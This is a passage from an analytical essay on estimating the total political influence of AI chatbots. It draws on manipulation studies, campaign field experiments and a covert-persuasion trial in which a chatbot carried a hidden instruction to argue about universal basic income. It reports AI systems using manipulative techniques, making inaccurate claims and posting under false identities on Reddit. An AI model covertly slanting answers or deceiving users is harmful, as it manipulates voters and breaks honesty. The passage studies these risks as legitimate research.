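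Counting manipulative acts does not entirely avoid the problem of adding up small wrongs. When Akbulut and colleagues told Gemini only to help simulated users reach a decision, 1.9% of its replies contained a manipulative technique. At that rate, 100 million replies would include 1.9 million manipulative ones. Many might be trivial, such as a mild appeal to guilt, and someone must still decide whether so many trivial wrongs amount to a serious one. A limit on the rate is simpler to apply, but it allows a chatbot with ten times as many users to manipulate ten times as often.

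Honest but one-sided influence is a bigger problem for the view. Suppose 10 million voters ask a chatbot about a proposed tax. Every answer opens with the best argument against the tax, gives accurate figures and covers the arguments in favour in one sentence. Nobody who read one answer would call it manipulative. If the emphasis turns a net 1% of these voters, or 100,000 people, against the tax, an evaluator who checks only for manipulative techniques will still report nothing.

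The policy experiments suggest that this can happen. The version of Gemini told not to deceive used none of the eight techniques in more than 90% of its replies, yet it still changed far more minds than the cards did. A defender of the view may answer that good arguments ought to change minds, and that newspapers have always had editorial lines. But readers usually know a newspaper's politics and can allow for them, while participants in these experiments did not know that Gemini was favoring one side.

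Some philosophers think secrecy is enough to make influence manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes a prominent account, by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, on which manipulation is hidden influence. On that account, an accurate reply can be manipulative if it serves an aim that the user could not easily discover. The account has trouble with guilt trips and nagging, which can seem manipulative even though they are hard to miss. It is also little help when a model's slant arises by accident in training, because there may be no secret aim.

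A campaign may also be manipulative even if no single message is. In *Social Media, Emergent Manipulation, and Political Legitimacy*, Pham, Rubel and Castro argue that the wrong in targeted political advertising and organised disinformation cannot be reduced to their effects on individuals. An evaluator who accepted this would have to examine a chatbot's answers together, as evaluators who add up small effects already do.

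### Whether selective emphasis is manipulation

The simplest reply is to count the slant as manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues already list cherry-picking as manipulation, because leaving out relevant facts directs attention away from them. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry also allows that choosing which accurate information to include can manipulate people. The tax chatbot would then count as manipulative even though every sentence it wrote was true.

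Judging the method is difficult because every answer leaves something out. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that any conversation has to structure information somehow, and that only some ways of doing so are manipulative. But the encyclopedia entry reports no consensus on which psychological mechanisms make a subtle influence manipulative. If every selection of information counts as manipulation, a rule against manipulation would forbid answering questions. An evaluator who counts only unfair selection needs a standard of fairness, and people who disagree about the tax will probably disagree about that standard too. The view then loses its main advantage, which was sparing evaluators political judgements.

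Some defenders of subtle influence argue that if slant is unavoidable, nobody can object to deliberate slant. The encyclopedia entry counters with the example of a crowded subway carriage, where passengers cannot help bumping into each other, but a man is still not entitled to bump his rival for a job out of the door. This is convincing about deliberate slant, but it depends on intention, which a transcript rarely reveals, and an accidental slant would change just as many votes.

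An evaluator can partly test a model for slant without deciding what a perfectly balanced answer would be. They can ask the model about the same policy thousands of times and record which arguments it leaves out, or ask it for the case for and the case against a policy and compare how much effort it puts into each. Both methods could expose a consistent slant that no single reply reveals, but the evaluator would still have to judge how much space a weak argument deserves.

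### Informed deliberation as a standard

A standard of fair influence might instead come from a process that people on different sides accept. In a deliberative poll, organisers ask a random sample of citizens for their opinions, then ask again after the citizens have received balanced briefings, discussed the issues in small groups and questioned competing experts. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares opinion changes in such polls with those that follow a conversation with a chatbot.

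The 4,088 American participants each talked to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters discussed policy and the rest chatted about travel. The 65 policy proposals came from four deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as tax, voting, energy and chatbots. The models had instructions to act as discussion partners and not to persuade anyone.

Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain it after the policy chats. This pattern did not appear among people who talked about travel. The gap between Democrats and Republicans had shrunk by an average of 0.31 points on a ten-point scale in the polls, but it did not shrink after the chats. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be too ready to agree with their users, but did not test this.

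Hewitt and colleagues call their benchmark procedural because people have to accept only a process, not a particular conclusion, but the benchmark still compares results. A chatbot that lied could pass if its lies moved people in the same direction as informed discussion, and Hewitt and colleagues accept that a match does not prove that people reasoned in the same way. The comparison is therefore most useful alongside a search for manipulative techniques. The comparison could flag the tax chatbot, even though every answer was accurate, if deliberation had made citizens more favourable to the tax.

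This standard depends on having a recent deliberative poll on the right question. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because the facts had changed since the last poll, and an issue that emerges a month before an election will not have one. Organisers also choose what goes into the briefings, so the standard has some slant of its own. And a chatbot may sometimes draw on important information that the deliberators lacked, in which case a mismatch with the poll would count in the chatbot's favour.

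Small effects are also hard to detect. Hewitt and colleagues found no reliable differences in influence among the six models, but only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model. A group of that size is too small to detect a slant that changes the mind of one user in a hundred.

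## The view that the total effect is small as well

Evaluators could set most of these arguments aside if AI persuasion changed very little even in total. Sceptics accept that chatbots can change minds in an experiment but doubt that this happens often in ordinary life, and research on election campaigns gives them good reason for doubt. If the sceptics are right, multiplying an experiment's per-user effect by the number of users greatly overstates the aggregate effect.

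### Receiving and accepting a message

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller says that a person must receive a message, which means coming across it and taking it in, and then accept it before it can change their opinion. The chance of persuading someone is therefore the chance that they receive the message multiplied by the chance that they accept it if they do. An experiment that pays people to watch an advertisement makes it almost certain that they receive it. If one in ten people who receive the advertisement accept it, it would persuade about 10% of participants, but only 1% of voters if one in ten voters received it.

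The two steps also work against each other. People who follow politics closely receive most political messages, but they know enough to recognise and reject the ones that conflict with their views. People who pay little attention would be easier to persuade but seldom hear the messages.

Chatbots face the same difficulty. Simon (2026, *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*) calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and thinks getting someone's attention is much harder. Tadepalli (2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*) adds that experiments also make people readier to accept what the AI says, because those who volunteer for a long political conversation may not hold their views strongly, and they treat the AI as a trusted source by default. This would explain why AI systems beat championship debaters in experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026, *AI systems out-persuade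 expert humans*), while the secretly persuasive chatbot that Velez and colleagues tested for eight weeks moved opinion by only about one percentage point.

### What election campaigns achieve

The best evidence on persuasion outside the laboratory comes from field experiments, in which a real campaign randomly chooses which voters to contact and which to leave out. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier American studies, most of them randomised, with nine new ones. These are the averages from the earlier studies, which covered mail, phone calls, doorstep visits and advertising. The 95% interval is the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well.

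| Type of election and timing | Average effect on support (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.1 | −0.3 to 0.6 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.1 | −0.2 to 4.5 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.6 | −2.5 to 1.4 |
| Primary | 4.5 | −1.4 to 10.4 |
| Ballot measure | 3.2 | 1.4 to 5.0 |

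Kalla and Broockman's best guess is that contact in the last two months of a general election persuades about one voter in 800. The most optimistic figure they think the studies could support is one in 175.

Kalla and Broockman conclude that the contact itself had no effect on average. Rival campaigns cancelling each other out, a common explanation for such results, can't be the reason here, because an opponent who doesn't know which voters are in the experiment can't reply only to those the campaign contacted.

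Their own studies help to show which of Zaller's steps fails. In these experiments, door-to-door canvassers from the organisation Working America made the case for a candidate to some voters and gave others an unrelated message. Both scripts began in the same way, so the researchers could compare only voters who had answered the door. Voters in the first group had therefore received the message about the candidate, yet in the last two months of the 2016 campaign the experiments found an average effect of almost exactly zero. Poor canvassing is an unlikely explanation, since the same organisation had raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in a Philadelphia primary the year before.

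Kalla and Broockman think that late in a general election, voters have already heard every argument they are likely to remember, and most of them vote by party label, which primaries and ballot measures lack. Early contact can work because the arguments are still new, but the effect fades. In August 2016, canvassing raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio by about six points. By election day the effect had vanished, and further canvassing closer to the election did not restore it. In a later study of the 2020 presidential race, Broockman and Kalla found that messages about Joe Biden moved voters more than messages about Donald Trump, whom voters already knew well.

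Campaigns can sometimes do better by finding out who is persuadable. Working America ran early experiments to see which voters responded, then concentrated on similar people. *What campaigns need to know about the difficulty of persuading* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017), a summary for campaigners, reports that this gained an extra 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race. The evidence is weaker than for the main result, because the researchers could not randomise the later canvassing and acknowledge that the successes might be flukes. Few campaigns can afford such experiments, but a company with millions of conversations a day could run them continually.

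Advertising has similarly small effects. During the 2016 presidential campaign, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck showed 34,000 people either campaign advertisements or one for car insurance (*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*). Across 59 experiments with 49 political advertisements, the average advertisement moved opinion of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and voting intentions by a statistically insignificant 0.7 percentage points.

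The researchers found little sign that the small average hid large effects on particular people. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded to a similar degree, as did people inside and outside the most contested states. This makes it less likely that the advertisements were converting one large group while driving away another, although the study did not examine some traits that might matter, such as personality.

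Each participant saw only one or two advertisements, and one critic has compared such tests to feeding someone a single potato chip and checking their health. In *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023) tested an entire campaign. Acronym, a left-leaning organisation, spent $8.9 million over eight months on social media advertisements against Trump in five contested states. It aimed them at about 1.7 million voters, who saw an average of 754 each, or roughly three a day, and kept nearly 290,000 others as a control group. The campaign changed turnout by −0.06 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.30 to 0.17.

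Within this average, turnout rose by 0.4 points among people who leaned towards Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump, though the difference was only just statistically significant. Each group had a little over 500,000 members, so if the advertisements had reached all of them, there would have been about 2,100 more voters in the first group and 1,500 fewer in the second. Biden's gain would have been smaller than these figures suggest, because some people in each group vote against their apparent leaning. It would also have been spread over five states, and he won Arizona alone by about 10,500 votes.

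Aggarwal and colleagues could see who voted but not whom they voted for, so the advertisements might have changed people's choice of candidate without affecting turnout. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) partly addressed this by randomising a smaller set of advertisements and measuring the Democrats' share of the vote in each precinct. They also found a very small effect.

### AI in the 2026 midterms

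Tadepalli reports that campaigns in the American midterm elections of November 2026 spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, with Republicans responsible for about 90% of it. If the advertisements had changed many minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races.

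Campaigns also used chatbots to text voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, Ace Parsi, who is "personally pretty against AI" but used it to text voters. Such chatbots can hold thousands of conversations in a day if enough voters reply. Tadepalli, citing CBS News, reports that one campaign had a response rate of 1.7%, and that 10–20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more.

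A company that sells these systems gave higher figures in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), saying that 5–10% of people reply and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. The lower and higher figures together imply between 1,700 and 20,000 long conversations for every million people texted. Even if one in ten of those conversations won a vote, which would be impressive, the campaign would gain only 170 to 2,000 votes. Because so few people engage, cheap AI labour also does not make persuasion nearly free. In a simulation that Simon cites, once the cost of reaching people is included, persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot, compared with $100 by traditional methods.

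Foreign influence campaigns have had trouble finding an audience too. Tadepalli notes that none of the five covert operations in OpenAI's first report on those using its models scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they spread. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, and one that passed for ordinary conversation would be harder to catch.

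AI persuasion has had at least one striking success outside the laboratory. Researchers in Zurich secretly used GPT-4o to post on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reports that the AI accounts were more persuasive than about 98% of the forum's users. The posts sometimes claimed a false identity, such as that of a trauma counsellor. However, people who post on this forum have already agreed to listen, so the AI did not have to win their attention. Linch gives more weight to the apparent scarcity of AI persuasion elsewhere, and guesses that AI systems are currently between a typical person and a typical professional in general persuasive ability.

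### Why the midterm result is weak evidence

The response rates are more informative than the election result, because nobody knows how Republicans would have done without their AI advertisements. If the advertisements gained them one point while an unpopular president lost them five, they would have done worse overall even though the advertisements worked. A party may also spend more because it expects to lose, which would make spending look useless or even harmful.

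Tadepalli partly avoids this problem by comparing the result with the polls, which should already reflect the president's unpopularity. But the polls also reflect any persuasion that happened before the pollsters called. Some campaigns had been running AI-generated advertisements since January, so only a late shift would have made Republicans beat their polls.

Polls also miss by several points for reasons unrelated to persuasion, such as supporters of one party being less willing to answer. Suppose their errors follow a bell curve with an SD of 4 points. A result four points better for Democrats than the polls predicted is then only about 1.3 times as likely if the advertisements had no effect as if they gained Republicans one point that the polls failed to register. If the unregistered gain was ten points, the ratio is about 280. The result is therefore good evidence against an enormous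 late effect but almost no evidence about a small one.

The opposite result would have been just as hard to interpret. Before the 2026 Wisconsin Supreme Court election, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, used an AI assistant to text undecided voters, Wisconsin Public Radio reported. The assistant messaged more than a million people, according to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*. Taylor won, but that does not show the assistant helped.

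The advertisements are also poor evidence about chatbots. Voters can ignore a campaign video made with AI as easily as any other video. The advertisements' failure suggests that making political advertisements more cheaply does not make them more convincing, which is a different question from whether a conversation can change someone's mind.

An effect of the size that worries evaluators would be very hard to detect in opinion polls. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point change in support between two polls, each poll would need about 39,000 respondents, and most have closer to 1,000. Even with samples that large, a small change in who agrees to answer could hide a real shift or create the appearance of one. Polls that show no swing therefore don't rule out a one-point shift, though sceptics can fairly reply that the difficulty of detecting an effect is no reason to believe it exists.

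### How a chatbot differs from a campaign

Coppock and colleagues accept that the small effects they found could decide a close election, and that a whole campaign could matter a great deal if the effects of successive advertisements add up. An effect the size of Kalla and Broockman's estimate could also decide a close election. If a system reached half of 10 million voters and won over one in 800, it would gain 6,250 votes and move the margin by 0.125 points. In the earlier example of a tied forecast with an SD of 4 points, the chance of changing the winner would be a little over 1%. If the system won over one in 175, the chance would be nearly 6%. The data are also compatible with no effect or a slight backlash, so these figures show only that the campaign research has not ruled out an effect that would matter at scale.

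A popular chatbot may also get through both of Zaller's steps more easily than a campaign does. Users start the conversation, so the chatbot doesn't have to interrupt anyone. They also may not reject a slanted answer, since it carries no party label showing that it conflicts with their views. The campaign studies found larger effects where that label was missing, as in ballot measures, and where voters knew less about the candidates. The New Republic's *Do political ads even work* describes research by Vavreck and two co-authors on television advertising from 2000 to 2018, which found small effects overall but significantly larger ones in contests below the presidential race. People may be especially likely to consult a chatbot about an obscure local race or a confusing ballot measure.

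A campaign's opponents can see its advertisements and answer them, but they may not know that a chatbot is slanted. Rival campaigns cancelling each other out can't explain Kalla and Broockman's results, but competition still matters to their theory because voters who have heard both sides learn little from one more message. On a subject that neither party is discussing, a chatbot's answer might be the only argument a user hears. This advantage should shrink if the subject becomes important, since users will hear about it elsewhere and the side that loses out will have a reason to test popular chatbots and publicise any bias.

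The sceptics' case is therefore strongest for unsolicited messages to voters about well-known candidates shortly before a general election. It is weaker for slanted answers to questions people choose to ask, though the effect will still be small if few users raise the subject. The case is weakest outside elections, because a parent who asks whether a vaccine is safe, or a saver choosing between two funds, has usually not spent months hearing both sides argue.

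## How far AI moves people in experiments and in ordinary use

When researchers assign people to discuss a political issue with a chatbot, one conversation of about ten minutes often shifts the average opinion by around ten points on a 100-point scale. Velez and colleagues let people use a chatbot for whatever they liked while it covertly argued a position for eight weeks, and the effect was about a tenth that of a single open conversation. To estimate the total effect across users, researchers have to decide which result to multiply by the number of users, and that depends on why the results differ.

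### Conversations that researchers assign

Early experiments suggested that AI was about as persuasive as people. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found an average difference in persuasiveness of 0.02 SD, indistinguishable from zero. But four of the seven studies tested a single written message, mostly from GPT-3 models, and newer models are much more persuasive in conversation.

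*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in the United Kingdom with 19 models, 707 political issues and 76,977 responses. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The average effect across everything tested was 9.4 points on this scale, which the researchers call percentage points. GPT-4.5 moved people by 10.5 points in conversation, but by only 6.9 points when they read a 200-word message it had written.

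A model's training and instructions mattered more than its size. Two versions of GPT-4o, probably the same size, moved people by 8.6 and 11.8 points. Models told to use a lot of facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as they could. But when the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were rated accurate in fact-checking, compared with 78% under the other instructions.

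Giving the model information about the user added only 0.4 points, so someone who wants to shift a whole population's views gains little by tailoring the argument to each person. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points if they disagreed at the start.

Changing people's minds about candidates is harder than changing their minds about issues. In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for candidates in American, Canadian and Polish national elections. Conversations about Kamala Harris and Donald Trump moved American participants by a couple of points on a 100-point scale. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that this was substantially more than he would expect from campaign advertisements. In Canada and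 Poland, the chatbots shifted opposition supporters by up to 10 points, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). About one in ten participants there changed their voting intention, compared with one in 25 in the United States.

The small American effect fits Kalla and Broockman's explanation that voters are hard to move once they know the candidates well, though other differences between the countries could also explain it. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia points out, so a chatbot that hid its aim might have been more or less persuasive.

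Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with campaign advertisements. Their two experiments had 19,145 participants and tested seven models. In the first, chatbots argued that immigrants without legal status should qualify for the lower fees that state colleges charge residents. The conversations raised the share of supporters by 20.3 percentage points, and a video advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5. When chatbots argued against a higher minimum wage, they shifted support by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for a video. The minimum wage comparison is weaker because a technical fault left the video blank, so the researchers adjusted a result from an earlier study. In the second experiment, newer models argued against whatever each participant believed. Their effects ranged from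 11.8 points for Grok 4 to 18.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The short video advertisement shifted the views of 13.5% of participants on college fees, whereas the presidential advertisements that Coppock and colleagues tested moved voting intentions by less than one point. Both teams made people watch the advertisements and questioned them soon afterwards, so the subject probably explains much of the difference. The ratio of the chatbots' effect to the advertisement's may therefore be a better guide to real campaigns than either number alone. If chatbots are about twice as persuasive as advertisements, and advertisements change almost no votes in a presidential race, chatbots that replaced them might not change many votes either.

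### AI against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with people who had a strong incentive to win. They ran four experiments, with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 participants, and did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. In the first three experiments, which covered ten British policies, AI moved people by roughly 13 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary online workers, 6.9 for professional canvassers, 7.2 for the winners of a persuasion tournament and 8.3 for elite debaters.

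The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Many of them then spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, but this was not reliably higher than before.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write at the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to 12. Participants were almost equally likely to think their partner had made things up regardless of how many of the partner's claims were false.

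The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus participants gave to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. Compared with an unrelated conversation, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by about 7p, and talking to the AI raised it by 21p.

### How long the effects last

In a pilot for their field experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot on a platform they had built, and randomly varied the chatbot's hidden instructions. One version argued that social media is good for mental health, and the other gave a balanced account. The slanted version moved opinion by 0.17 SD, and later surveys measured how much of that shift remained. The pilot's percentages below are calculated from their results.

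| Experiment | Time between measurements | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues: GPT-4o on British issues | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues: American candidates | 1 month | About 33% |
| Velez and colleagues: social media pilot | 3 weeks | 58% |
| Velez and colleagues: social media pilot | 5–8 weeks | 35–48% |
| Velez and colleagues: social media pilot | About 9 weeks | 16% |
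| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues: British policies | 5–10 months | 14% |

Chen and colleagues asked for opinions only immediately after the conversation, so we can't tell from their experiments whether any change in opinion lasted. The figure for American candidates comes from Rand, as The Star reports.

These results suggest that a third to a half of the effect remains after a month and about a seventh remains for most of a year. The estimates for longer periods are imprecise. The pilot's final effect could easily have been zero, while the last row shows a fall from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 3.3. By then, the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Hackenburg and colleagues also gave the donors another £1 about four and a half months later and found no remaining effect on how much they donated.

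A chatbot's total effect on an election therefore depends on when people talk to it. A ten-point shift in the final week would be almost intact on polling day, while the same shift the previous winter might have shrunk to one or two points.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Assigned conversations could also understate how persuasive a chatbot can be, because participants don't know the chatbot and it gets only one attempt to persuade them. Users of a company's own assistant may already trust it, and it may have months to influence them.

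Velez and colleagues designed their main experiment to be closer to ordinary use. They emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. The platform had web search, voice and other features of commercial assistants, and participants could bring over their preferences from whichever AI they already used. For four weeks they got used to it by doing tasks such as planning trips. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups:

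- 1,422 people used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions.
- 1,106 people used the chatbot without that instruction.
- 632 people also used the chatbot without the instruction, but had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI at the end.

The researchers chose UBI because few Americans have firm views on it and it fits into conversations about jobs, money and automation. The chatbot's hidden instruction was to wait for such an opening and add one or two sentences for or against UBI, at most once per conversation. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

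| Outcome | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Support for UBI, average of three questions | 0.034 SD (95% interval: about 0 to 0.069) | 0.36 SD (0.31 to 0.41) |
| The same, in points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Share on the chatbot's side about paying $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (17 to 25) |

The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero on the three questions and indistinguishable from zero on the yes-or-no measure. Both models were able to persuade people, however. In a separate test with assigned conversations about UBI, DeepSeek V3.2 moved people by 0.56 SD and Claude Sonnet 5 by 0.82 SD.

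### Why the covert effect was so small

Many participants never encountered the argument. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned universal basic income to only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end of the study, these changes had raised the share to 60%.

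Exposure explains only part of the gap, however. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who heard the intended argument at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing the 0.034 SD effect by 0.51 gives about 0.07 SD for the people it reached, still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. In Zaller's terms, most of the gap arose after people had received the message.

The message was also much weaker. Sentences that named UBI totaled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one, and they appeared in the middle of an answer about something else. If AI persuades mainly by supplying a lot of information, as Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found, a passing remark should have little effect.

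Timing probably matters too. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect as soon as it ended, but a participant might have read the last covert argument weeks before the final survey. About a quarter of respondents had a conversation with a suitable opening within a day of that survey. Among them, the covert effect was 0.10 SD, or 0.14 SD for those the argument reached. This comparison is not randomised, and people who discuss money the day before a survey may be unusual, but the result is what we would expect if the effect fades over time.

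Velez and colleagues planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the initial covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the open conversation's 0.36 SD effect would have lasted. If a third to a half had survived for a month, as in other experiments, the remaining 0.12 to 0.18 SD would be roughly four or five times the covert effect, down from about ten times.

More opportunities to persuade did not lead to measurably more persuasion. The researchers used conversations from before the experiment to predict how often each person would give the chatbot a chance to persuade them. The third with the most predicted chances went on to average 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but there was no sign that the first group moved further. Weekly surveys also did not show the effect growing.

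The comparison cannot rule out an effect of repetition, because the two groups differed by only about one brief argument per person. If every covert conversation had contributed equally to the total effect of 0.034 SD, one more conversation would have added about 0.03 SD, which is too little for this comparison to detect.

The social media pilot is closer than the main experiment to what worries many people about commercial chatbots, because participants raised the subject themselves and got a slanted answer. The main experiment tested whether a chatbot can bring a subject into conversations about something else, which is harder. The pilot's immediate effect was 0.17 SD, about half that of the open conversation about UBI and five times the covert effect. However, participants in the pilot raised the subject because the researchers paid them to, so the result does not show how often people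 would get slanted answers in ordinary use.

### How often people discuss politics with a chatbot

Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic of 250,000 American conversations with its chatbot Claude in the last week of September 2026. About 0.51% were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. Politics, public policy and social issues together accounted for 5.75%. On the researchers' own platform, about 0.7% of conversations were about the midterm elections, 0.3% about immigration and 0.04% about abortion.

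These percentages make political persuasion look rarer than it is, because each person has many conversations. The covert chatbot mentioned UBI in only 3.4% of its conversations but reached 60% of its users, who had about 65 conversations each. If a subject came up at random in 0.5% of conversations, 28% of people with 65 conversations would encounter it at least once.

The real figure would be lower because some people return to the same subject repeatedly. For UBI, the same calculation predicts a reach of 89% of users, but the actual figure was 60%. People who bring up politics are also likely to follow it closely, which makes them harder to persuade. An evaluator should therefore ask how many different people discuss a subject and who they are, as well as how often it comes up.

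### What users noticed

Participants with the covert chatbot rated it slightly higher for feeling biased and for trying to persuade them, by 0.12 and 0.13 SD, or just over a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. They were also a little less willing to recommend the platform or keep using it. But they trusted it as much as the control group did and sent about as many messages, although the weekly payments gave them a reason to continue.

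Velez and colleagues see this as a constraint on companies, because a more forceful chatbot would be easier to spot and might drive users away. Suspicion can also weaken persuasion directly. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics and was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased.

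Still, the researchers could see the difference only by comparing about a thousand people who had the covert chatbot with about nine hundred who did not. No individual user could tell from a shift of a tenth of a point that something was wrong, and the users of a commercial chatbot have no control group. Outside auditors are better placed to notice covert persuasion because it has to appear in what the chatbot writes. They can send the chatbot the same questions every week and check whether its answers change.

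### From the experiment to a total

The covert chatbot argued against UBI with 903 people, nearly all of whom supported it, and for UBI with 519 people, nearly all of whom opposed it. The 0.034 SD is therefore the average distance that people moved away from their own opinion, not the change in overall support. Supporters moved by about 0.02 SD and opponents by about 0.06 SD. Because the larger group moved less, these shifts largely cancel, and overall support for UBI rises by less than 0.01 SD.

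A company that wanted more support for UBI would instead argue for it with everyone. The effects on different users would not cancel out, but many users would already agree and could move less. In the British experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, where the models argued for a fixed position regardless of the participant's view, the average effect was 9.4 points across all participants and 15.2 among those who disagreed. If the same ratio applied to the covert chatbot, pushing everyone one way would move the average user by about 0.02 SD. That is less per person than Velez and colleagues found, but it would change public opinion more than their chatbot would have.

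The instruction was also restrained and covered a single issue. A company could train a model to be more persuasive, which Velez and colleagues did not try, or have it argue at greater length and draw on biased sources. It could also slant answers on many subjects at once, for example towards one party. Nobody has tested whether small shifts on twenty issues would change someone's vote more than a small shift on one. The researchers point out that auditors would have more chances to find such a broad slant.

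Other aspects of the experiment probably made persuasion easier than usual. The researchers picked a subject on which opinions should be easy to change, paid people to keep chatting and added features that encouraged them to discuss economics. They expect smaller effects on more polarised issues and in prominent elections.

The total effect also depends on what the chatbot replaces. The control group in this experiment used a chatbot with no instruction about UBI. In everyday life, someone who asks a slanted chatbot about a policy might otherwise have read a slanted website. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that researchers do not yet know how often AI persuasion displaces other persuasion, and the net effect on society could be smaller or larger than an experiment suggests.

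### Two conclusions from one result

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk AI persuasion poses to democracy, because persuasive conversations are rare in ordinary use. They recommend that evaluations measure both how often persuasive content reaches users and how well it persuades them. They also write that an effect as small as the one they found could matter in a close election.

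The two conclusions are compatible because one compares the covert effect with the effect of an open conversation, and the other compares it with an election lead. Suppose 10 million people used a chatbot that pushed them all in one direction. An evaluator who relied on the open conversation's effect of 21 percentage points would predict that 2.1 million people would change sides, while one who relied on the covert effect of 1 point would predict 100,000. If the chatbot works covertly, the first estimate is 21 times too high, but 100,000 switched votes would still be enough to overturn the 150,000-vote lead in the earlier example.

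In the earlier example of a tied forecast with an SD of 4 points, a chatbot that moved one voter in a hundred from one candidate to the other would have about a 19% chance of changing the winner. This assumes that every voter uses the same slanted chatbot and that people's opinions of candidates are as easy to change as their opinions of UBI. If only a tenth of voters used it, the chance would be about 2%, and it would be lower still if opinions of the candidates were firmer.

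The experiment is also consistent with a wide range of totals. Applied to 10 million people, the 95% interval for the yes-or-no measure runs from a backlash of 160,000 to a gain of 370,000. That range includes zero, but it also includes more than enough votes to decide a close election.

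## How effects on a whole population are measured

The results of Velez and colleagues do not show whether a covert chatbot with 10 million users would change hundreds of thousands of minds or none. Researchers who want a narrower answer can run an experiment large enough to detect even a tiny effect. They can also measure the parts of the total separately, such as the effect of one message and the number of people who see it, and multiply them. A large experiment needs fewer assumptions, but usually only the company that owns a platform can run one.

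### Experiments on a whole platform

On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, almost every adult American who opened Facebook saw a message encouraging them to vote. In the experiment, reported in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012), about 60 million users saw a message with a link to local polling places, an "I Voted" button and pictures of up to six friends who had already clicked it. Another 611,000 saw the message without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no message.

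People can click a button without voting, so the researchers matched 6.3 million users to public records of who had voted. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among users who saw the message with their friends' pictures than among those who saw nothing. The message without pictures made no measurable difference.

Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election and spelled out how to turn such an effect into votes. They multiplied it by the number of matched users who had received the message, then divided by 0.4, because the records they had obtained covered about 40% of registered voters. For 2010, the same method gives:

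6.3 million × 0.0039 ÷ 0.4 ≈ 60,000 extra votes

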